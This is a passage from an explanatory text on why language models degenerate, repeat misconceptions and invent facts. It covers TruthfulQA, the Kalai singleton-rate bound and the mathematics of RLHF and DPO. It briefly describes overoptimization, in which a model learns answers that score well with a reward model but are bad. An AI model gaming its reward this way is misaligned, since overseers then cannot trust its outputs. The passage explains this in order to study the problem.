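The looping passages really were far more probable under the model than human writing, with a perplexity of 1.5 against 12.4, so they did not result from a failure of the search. This can happen even with a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but in practice nobody will see it, because far more sequences have about 60 heads. Holtzman and colleagues added a reason specific to language. People avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps moving to less predictable, more informative words. The researchers therefore doubted that larger models trained with the same objective would solve the problem.

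Researchers disagreed about whether the fault lay in how tokens are picked or in how models are trained. Holtzman and colleagues changed only how the software picks tokens. Their method, nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and drops the rest. This brought repetition down to 0.4% and perplexity to 13.1, both close to the figures for human text. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later proved that dropping tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur at that point. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective for giving too much probability to repetition and common words. They trained models to make unwanted repeats less likely,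 and human judges preferred the resulting text to text from nucleus sampling. Neither approach deals with truth, since a popular misconception isn't repetitive and is probable enough not to be dropped.

These results come from open-ended writing by a 2019 model, and the most probable text isn't always so poor. Stiennon and colleagues set the temperature to zero for their final evaluations because it gave better summaries than nucleus sampling or higher temperatures. Their summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, which left little room for loops, and the post being summarized largely determined what a summary should contain.

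Short summaries also allow a more direct test of whether the more probable of two texts is the better one. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries by the same model and checked how often people preferred the one to which a supervised fine-tuned model gave the higher probability. When the summaries came from supervised models, people preferred the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. When they came from a model trained with feedback, people preferred the more probable one in only 47% to 48% of pairs, which is no better than the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons to score summaries, picked the preferred summary in 62% of those same pairs, about as often as the judges agreed with one another.

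Length accounts for some of this. Each extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one, so a shorter summary usually has a higher probability. Among the pairs from the feedback-trained model, the more probable summary was the shorter one about 70% of the time, while the judges preferred the longer one in 56% of pairs. But the figures for length were much the same among pairs from the supervised model of equal size, and there the judges still preferred the more probable summary 54% of the time, so length doesn't explain the drop in agreement. A more likely reason is that feedback had already removed most of the clumsy summaries that can be recognized by their low probability, leaving differences that the prediction objective doesn't measure. Computing the probabilities with a supervised model of 6.7 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion didn't change the result.

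## How imitation leads to false statements

An imitative falsehood is a false statement that a model makes because people often write it, such as a popular misconception. A model can also invent a fact, such as a date of birth, when the text requires a detail it never learned. A model that predicts human text more accurately repeats misconceptions more reliably, but it invents fewer facts because it has learned more real ones.

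### Repeating what people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and superstition. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The professor and conspiracy prompts described earlier come from the same study.

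The researchers wrote a first set of questions, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing those on the model. The scores don't show how often GPT-3 produced false statements in ordinary use, since over half of the questions were kept partly because it had failed them.

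An answer counted as true if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" passed. The researchers separately marked whether each answer was informative. Their results for GPT-3 were:

| Size and prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, default prompt | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion, default prompt | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion, default prompt | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
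| 175 billion, default prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

(The 20.4% for the default prompt is well below the 38% that Andreas quotes for a standard prompt.)

The larger models were less truthful, which surprised many people because larger models do better on most tests. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models similar to GPT-3, the share of truthful answers also fell, from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

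Larger models were less truthful because they gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative. Such answers made up about 23% of the smallest GPT-3's answers and 2% of the largest model's, which accounts for the whole fall in truthfulness. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, so the larger models mostly gave false answers where the smaller ones had given empty ones. A multiple-choice version of the test removes the effect of uninformative answers by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to fixed true and false answers. Larger models did worse on that version too, but no model did significantly better than random guessing.

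Lin and colleagues also tested whether the questions were confusing. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. The selection of questions had some effect on the scores. On the 380 questions that the researchers had not tried on GPT-3 beforehand, its largest version had an average truth score of 0.28, slightly above the 0.26 of the 6.7-billion-parameter version but below the 0.38 of the smallest. So the evidence that larger models repeat more misconceptions is fairly good across the whole range of sizes, but weak among the largest models.

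The human score of 94% came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It shows that a careful person can find the right answers, but a model trained on web text imitates people in general, and the score doesn't measure how often they get the answers right.

By 2022, outside groups had tested four newer models: InstructGPT, a model from Anthropic, DeepMind's Gopher, and WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. All four did better than the original GPT-3. Groups tested three of them at several sizes, and the largest versions began to do better again, but slowly. Lin and colleagues calculated that on a straight-line projection, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, although they expected faster progress. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always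 had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, its larger models still did worse than its smaller ones.

The finding that larger models are less truthful came from models trained mainly to predict text, and later training could reverse the trend. TruthfulQA is a poor measure of recent models. Its questions and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A model could also get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "No comment" every time.

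### Inventing what the model never learned

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. There is no popular misconception about Kalai's birthday, and if the model had been repeating one, it would probably have given the same date each time.

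DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, but the researchers trace errors like this to pretraining. They revised their argument for publication in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that a model fitted to the distribution of its training text will produce certain kinds of error even if that text contains no errors. The proof compares writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, a task that researchers understand better.

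Every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors. For birthdays, E contains statements with wrong dates, and V contains statements with right dates and admissions of ignorance. As before, p is the distribution of the training text and q is the model's. The training text contains no errors, so p assigns zero probability to everything in E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that q assigns to E.

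Now imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. For each one, the question is "Is this output valid?" A language model doesn't normally answer such questions, but its probabilities can supply a verdict. The researchers count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then, for any model,

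err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training text they make up.

The proof deals separately with the two ways a verdict can be wrong:

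- **The model accepts an error.** Each error has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of coming up in the test. The model gives an accepted error a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- **The model rejects a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share r of the training text. They add r/2 to err_iiv, because only half of the test comes from that text. The model must give all the statements it rejects, valid or not, a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, must be on errors.

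Adding the two parts gives the bound.

As an example of how the terms work, suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone it has no information about, and assigns the same probability to each of the 365 days. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. It classifies every wrong date correctly but the true date incorrectly, which makes err_iiv one half. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

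Spelling is different because it follows patterns. A model that has learned them can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound allows a model that makes no spelling mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled examples, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture, however many examples it has.

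### Why the loss keeps δ small

A large δ would make the bound useless, so the argument depends on pretraining keeping it small. To see why it does, take all the statements that the model accepts, multiply their probabilities by some number s, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. Write p(T) for the share of the training text made up of accepted statements, and q(T) for the total probability that the model gives them. The loss becomes

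L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln[1 + (s − 1)q(T)]

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is q(T) − p(T), which equals δ up to sign. If accepted statements make up 80% of the text and the model gives them only 70%, the slope is −0.1, so a small increase in s lowers the loss. Whenever δ isn't zero, changing s slightly in one direction lowers the loss. A network flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment should therefore end training with a small δ.

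Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, which is agreement between the probability a model gives to a claim and how often such claims are true. It is weak because δ is measured at only one threshold. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though its probabilities wouldn't distinguish true statements from false ones. The researchers also cite evidence that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

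### Facts that appear once

To apply the bound, we need to know how many facts a model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so knowing one doesn't help you predict another. Birthdays are nearly arbitrary in this sense. They use the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

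Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Two hundred people appear once each, and 80 well-known people appear ten times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. (It is not 200/280, the share of people who appear once.)

This rate estimates how often the next birthday statement would be about someone new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we treat each of the 1,000 statements in turn as the next one, 200 are about someone the other 999 don't mention. So if people keep writing about birthdays in the same way, roughly 20% of new statements will be about someone the training text never mentioned. A calibrated base model will produce statements about such people too, and it can only guess their dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of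 birthday facts wrong.

The proof treats the birthdays of unmentioned people as if someone had drawn them at random after training finished. This is legitimate because nothing in the training text depends on them. The model's verdicts on these people's dates are then no better than coin tosses on average, so err_iiv is about half of their share, and doubling it gives the singleton rate. In full, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

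err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about 0.5%. The term with N allows for chance and shrinks slowly as N grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion, before subtracting δ. In the example with 1,000 statements, the formula guarantees no minimum error rate, although 20% is still a reasonable estimate.

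The proof allows for a model that correctly recalls every fact it saw, even those it saw only once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal learner that memorises every answer in the training text and guesses evenly among the possible answers for people whose answers don't appear there. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate in the birthday example is at most about 19.9%, plus an allowance for chance. No calibrated learner can do much better. A real network, which also forgets or confuses some of what it has seen, will usually do worse.

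Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. The ideal learner produces "I don't know" as often as it appears in the text, but people write it when they lack the answer, which isn't necessarily when the model lacks it. The model would need a record of the gaps in its own knowledge, which human text doesn't contain.

The singleton rate also leaves some well-known errors unexplained. Language models have often invented references, even though publications usually appear in many places, such as library catalogues, reference lists and their authors' web pages, and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores this kind of information less reliably than a plain database of titles would. Their general bound allows for such failures, because a poor model also misclassifies statements, but it doesn't predict how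 common the failures will be.

### A test on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the rate of false statements changes with how often facts appear in the training data. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items about a film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. Each model trained on 10,000 such lists and then generated another 10,000. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

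This supports the direction of the theory's prediction, but the error rate was only about half the singleton rate. The full bound allows this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose as more facts appeared only once. However, the simpler rule that models make at least 20% errors when 20% of facts appear once would have been wrong for these models. Miao and Kearns say they used the bound to decide what to vary and did not check it strictly, because the exact relationship changed with the type of model and data.

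They then fine-tuned four small networks, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on 10,000 made-up biographies. Again, the networks made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made the networks miscalibrated by repeating some training examples. With the smallest T5 network, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. With GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, the same late repetition increased false statements. Repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8% to 10%.

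These experiments are useful because the researchers knew every fact in the data, whereas nobody knows every fact in a leading model's training text. But the experiments are very small, and nobody has shown that the numbers carry over to a large pretrained model. The test was also not entirely independent of the theory. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Those initials and institutions match Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original version of the bound in 2024.

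### Whether invented facts are inevitable

The result in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applies only to calibrated models. A model that always says "I don't know" never invents anything. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the bound no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues give the more useful example of a program that answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that invented facts are inevitable only for base models.

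A base model that exactly matched the distribution of error-free text would make no errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of training text. The result therefore applies to base models that learn from a limited amount of text and fit it well. It is also only a lower bound on the error rate, so miscalibration makes a low error rate possible but does not guarantee it. For example, a model that gives a single random date for each unknown person, with complete confidence, also has a δ close to 1, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

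Post-training can reward a model for declining to answer. OpenAI points out that recognizing when to decline may be easier for a weaker model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue that invented facts survive post-training largely because benchmarks reward guessing.

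A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but it then gives fewer valid answers too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off between validity and breadth, the range of valid things a model can say. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the results, for many kinds of language, any model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

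As a simple example, suppose a model sees the numbers 4, 8, 16 and 32 and has to produce more of the same kind. The rule might be "powers of two" or "even numbers". Producing 64 is safe under both rules, but a model that produces only powers of two will miss most of the valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". A model that also produces other even numbers, such as 6, will make errors if the rule is "powers of two". Unlike birthdays, these numbers follow a rule, but the examples fit more than one.

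The repetition experiments involve a similar trade-off. Miao and Kearns explain that repeating some facts makes the model more likely to produce statements it has learned well and less likely to produce uncertain ones. They warn that the model may then produce the repeated facts too often. The fall in false statements may therefore come partly from the model covering a narrower range of facts.

### Errors about facts the model knows

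A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the facts it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a frequent association in the training text can override a detail in the prompt. In one of their examples, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do when they write about short distances, even though the user needs to have the car at the car wash.

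To test the idea, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, apart from one fact that ruled one of them out. They gave eight versions of current models the two names and asked which scientist the description fitted. They also asked about the deciding facts in two separate questions. The error rate ranged from 2.5% for one setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Depending on the version, 36% to 80% of the errors came in cases where the model had answered both questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six versions made no errors.

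This is good evidence that missing knowledge doesn't explain all false answers. The evidence that frequency causes them is much weaker. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model produces the more frequent association. But one assumption is that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, which is much of what they need to show. They also had no access to the models' training text, so they could not count how often each association appeared.

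Hu and colleagues also checked the effect of fame, and all eight versions made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For Claude at the low setting, the error rate was 17% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% when he or she was not. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which models just prefer names that appear more often, because that preference should have led to more errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations that matter are more specific, such as one between a scientist and a particular prize or university.

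Their explanation is compatible with the singleton bound, since it excludes cases where a model makes a false statement because it hasn't learned the fact. But the two kinds of error may need different remedies. Repeating a fact more often in the training text makes a model more likely to learn it, but may do little for a model that has already learned the fact and fails to use it.

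## How feedback changes what the model is trained towards

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning compare a model's probabilities with text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores answers the model wrote itself, based on people's judgements of similar answers.

### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which were written by the model in training, earlier versions of it, or Reddit users. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank answers to about 33,000 prompts.

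Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, and the model writes far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. To make theirs, Stiennon and colleagues added a layer to the fine-tuned summariser so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

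The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns these numbers into predictions. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. The loss on each comparison is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

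The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scored the preferred answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored the preferred answer 2 points below. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, but the reward model predicts which of two answers a person preferred instead of predicting the next token.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this doesn't change the best final model either. Stiennon and colleagues were therefore able to set the average score of the Reddit users' own summaries to zero.

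The formula assumes that each answer has a single score that all raters share. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this assumption is unreasonable when developers pool many people's judgements. A group's combined preferences can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

### Training the model on the reward

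The language model then writes answers to more prompts, and each answer receives a total reward of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. If the model has become more likely to write an answer than it was at the start, the second term is a deduction. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence of the model from its starting point, so training raises

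J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Roughly, it compares each answer's total reward with the model's average for that prompt, then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more probable and those of worse ones less probable. In the earlier example, 50% of people give a misconception, 30% give the right answer and 20% say that they don't know. If the rewards for these answers are −1, +1 and 0, the average reward at the start is −0.2, so training makes both the right answer and "I don't know" more probable. Once the model is usually right, "I don't know" scores below average and starts to become less probable.

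Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored only complete summaries, so a low score didn't show which token was at fault. The algorithm had to estimate that from many samples.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL term. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single answer, and it keeps the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain the collapse. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, even if another scores only slightly lower. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues cite experiments on translation, dialogue, story writing and computer code in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent or less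 varied. The second reason matters because a reward model's scores are unreliable for unfamiliar text, so a model that moves too far from its starting point can learn to give bad answers that score well, a problem known as overoptimization.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that the penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy on the training tasks, and that it can limit how much a weak starting model improves. The penalty may also be less necessary than the theory suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point.

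Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their model worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced the damage by mixing in updates that raised the probability of pretraining text. InstructGPT's final stage of training therefore still included some ordinary text prediction.

### The distribution that RLHF aims at

It is possible to work out exactly which distribution would score highest on this objective. For a single prompt, with x left out, we can write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and combine the two sums:

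J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression under π(y) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all answers, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Nothing the model does can change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best possible model is π*:

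π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

RLHF takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales. With β = 0.5, the misconception example works out as follows:

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 50% | −1 | 0.135 | 0.068 | 3% |
| Right answer | 30% | +1 | 7.389 | 2.217 | 89% |
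| "I don't know" | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 8% |

Training on the prediction loss would have pulled a model that nearly always answered correctly back towards being right 30% of the time. RLHF pushes the same starting model up to 89%. Rafailov and colleagues use a very similar example to explain that developers want a model to know about a misconception held by half of all people without asserting it in half of its answers.

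The penalty keeps the optimum below 100%. A model that was always right would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.3), or 0.602, which leaves 0.398. The model in the table gets an average reward of 0.865 and a penalty of 0.410, which leaves 0.455. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.1 the right answer's share is above 99.9%, and with β = 5 it is 38%. The result also depends on the raters' judgments. If they believed the misconception and swapped the +1 and the −1, the same formula would raise the misconception's share to 94%.

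Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

So two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they started with. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Standard language models never give any text a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be very close to it. With β = 0.5, an answer that starts a billion times less likely than another needs a reward more than 10 points higher to become equally likely.

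In practice such an answer has even less chance, because training can reward only what the model writes, and the model may never write it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that with one recent method, the model learns nothing if it starts with almost no chance of reaching the correct answer. This is one reason to begin with demonstrations, which can make a rare kind of answer common enough to be rewarded. Training on other prompts can also help, because a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately.

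### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule also multiplies a starting probability by a factor and rescales the results, and Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF is best understood as this kind of update. The starting model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of the right answer against the misconception are 30 to 50. The evidence favours the right answer by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so the posterior odds are about 33 to 1. A predictor revises its probabilities in the same way when the wording of a prompt suggests a careful writer. The mathematics is older than RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to research on control as well as to Korbak and colleagues.

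On this view, training can fail because the target distribution misrepresents what people want or because the model doesn't get close enough to the target. One can also choose other targets and reach them in other ways. To stop a model from swearing, for example, one can set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and keep the relative probabilities of the rest the same. The simplest way to sample from that target is to let the original model write and discard any text with a swear word, which requires no training.

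Korbak and colleagues go further and claim that RLHF works because it minimises a divergence, and that reinforcement learning has little to do with it. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term degrades the text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning do about as well as RLHF. This is a good argument for the KL term, but it doesn't show which values of β are sensible. Bayes' rule doesn't fix β, because a reward isn't an observation with a known probability, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in choosing such settings. Their account also doesn't explain an experimental finding they cite, that during RLHF the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

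### What feedback adds to demonstrations

Training on a demonstration raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, and other answers lose probability only because the total has to stay at 1. The demonstration doesn't mark any particular answer as bad. If contractors wrote only right answers to the misconception question, supervised fine-tuning would push the model away from "I don't know" as well as from the misconception. With the rewards in the example, which differ for these two answers, "I don't know" goes from less than half as likely as the misconception to about three times as likely.

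Rewards can also reflect how much an error matters. In the earlier biography example, the choice between "film" and "movie" added as much to the loss as the choice between the right and wrong year of birth. Suppose a judge scores both words equally but scores the right year 2 points higher than the wrong one. With β = 0.5, the optimum leaves "film" and "movie" at 50% each and raises the right year to 98%. This works only if the judge knows the right year and the network can identify it.

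Demonstrations only show the model how to continue text that a person wrote, whereas feedback covers what it does after its own text. If the model writes an odd token and then continues with nonsense, the whole answer scores badly and training makes that path less likely. The imitator that opened one of two boxes at random, then confidently expected a prize, would also score worse under feedback. The expert in the recordings never opens an empty box, but a reward for finding the prize would show that half of the model's guesses are wrong. Roboticists value training on a machine's own actions because it teaches the machine to recover from its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover explains much of the benefit for language models, which can't delete tokens they have written. Feedback can still make the first mistake less likely.

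Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and feedback also makes use of this. Checking that 89 and 97 are the factors of 8,633 takes a single multiplication, but finding them takes a search. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons of answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. *ReSyn* (2026) tested a version of this idea in which a language model, instead of a person, supplied either answers to problems or rules for checking answers, and another model used them in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on held-out problems rose fastest with the checking rules, even though some of the rules were probably wrong. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes research in which the advantage of methods that used a checker grew with data and computing power.

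For some tasks, judging an answer is no easier than writing one. To check an unfamiliar date of birth, a person has to look it up, just as they would to write it.

### Covering and concentrating

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π), where p is the distribution of the demonstrations and π is the model's distribution, so the model has to give some probability even to the careless demonstrations. RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π*), where π* is the target distribution. *TMPO* (2026) points out that an answer the model never gives adds nothing to the reverse divergence, so the model can leave it out.

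If a model can match its target exactly, both divergences are zero and the direction makes no difference. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, point out that the choice affects the result when the model can't do so. Suppose that a question has two equally good answers, and that a limited network can only produce one of these two distributions:

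| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Covers both answers | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrates on one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence is lower for the network that writes nonsense 30% of the time, because that network covers both good answers, while the reverse divergence is lower for the one that nearly always gives answer A. Most users who want one good answer would prefer the second network, but someone who asks for ten ideas would soon notice its lack of variety.

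Go and colleagues compared four divergences on 13 tasks, including reducing gender bias and keeping summaries factual, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. No divergence was best on every task, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, often gave a good balance between meeting the target and keeping outputs varied.

The direction of the divergence only partly explains why models lose variety under feedback. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the target itself is often narrow. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 90% of the time and by another 10% of the time, and both get the same reward. The target keeps the ratio of nine to one, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ even slightly, a small β exaggerates the difference. At β = 0.001, one of the values they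 discuss, a gap of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds of the method with the higher reward by about 22,000. In Bayesian terms, the evidence is then so strong that the prior has almost no influence except between answers with equal rewards.

To remedy this, they raise the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives. In the example with two methods and β = 0.5, adding 0.5 × ln 9, or about 1.1, to the rarer method's reward would make the two methods equally likely in the target. They report that this made the outputs of language models and of a model that designs molecules more varied without lowering their quality.

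A network that can't match its target may narrow its range of answers further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish passing from failing. When β is small, any advantage in the pass rate outweighs closeness to the starting model, so training favours a distribution that passes slightly more often even if it covers only a few of the correct answers. This is a theoretical prediction of the effect's direction, not its size.

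### Other kinds of feedback training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to give the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The term with Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

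−log σ(β log [π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

In the example, with β = 0.5, the right answer's rise from 30% to 89% corresponds to +0.54, and the misconception's fall from 50% to 3% corresponds to −1.46. These values differ by 2, as do the original rewards of +1 and −1.

Each step of DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher, and without this weighting the model's text could degenerate. DPO needs no new samples from the model during training, so it takes much less computation than PPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO.

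The judge can also be another language model. People then write the criteria for comparing or scoring answers instead of judging each pair themselves. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning, using a judge with 20 billion parameters, with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model with 120 billion. Reinforcement learning gave better results on every benchmark, despite using the smaller model. Supervised fine-tuning also made the trained model worse at mathematics.

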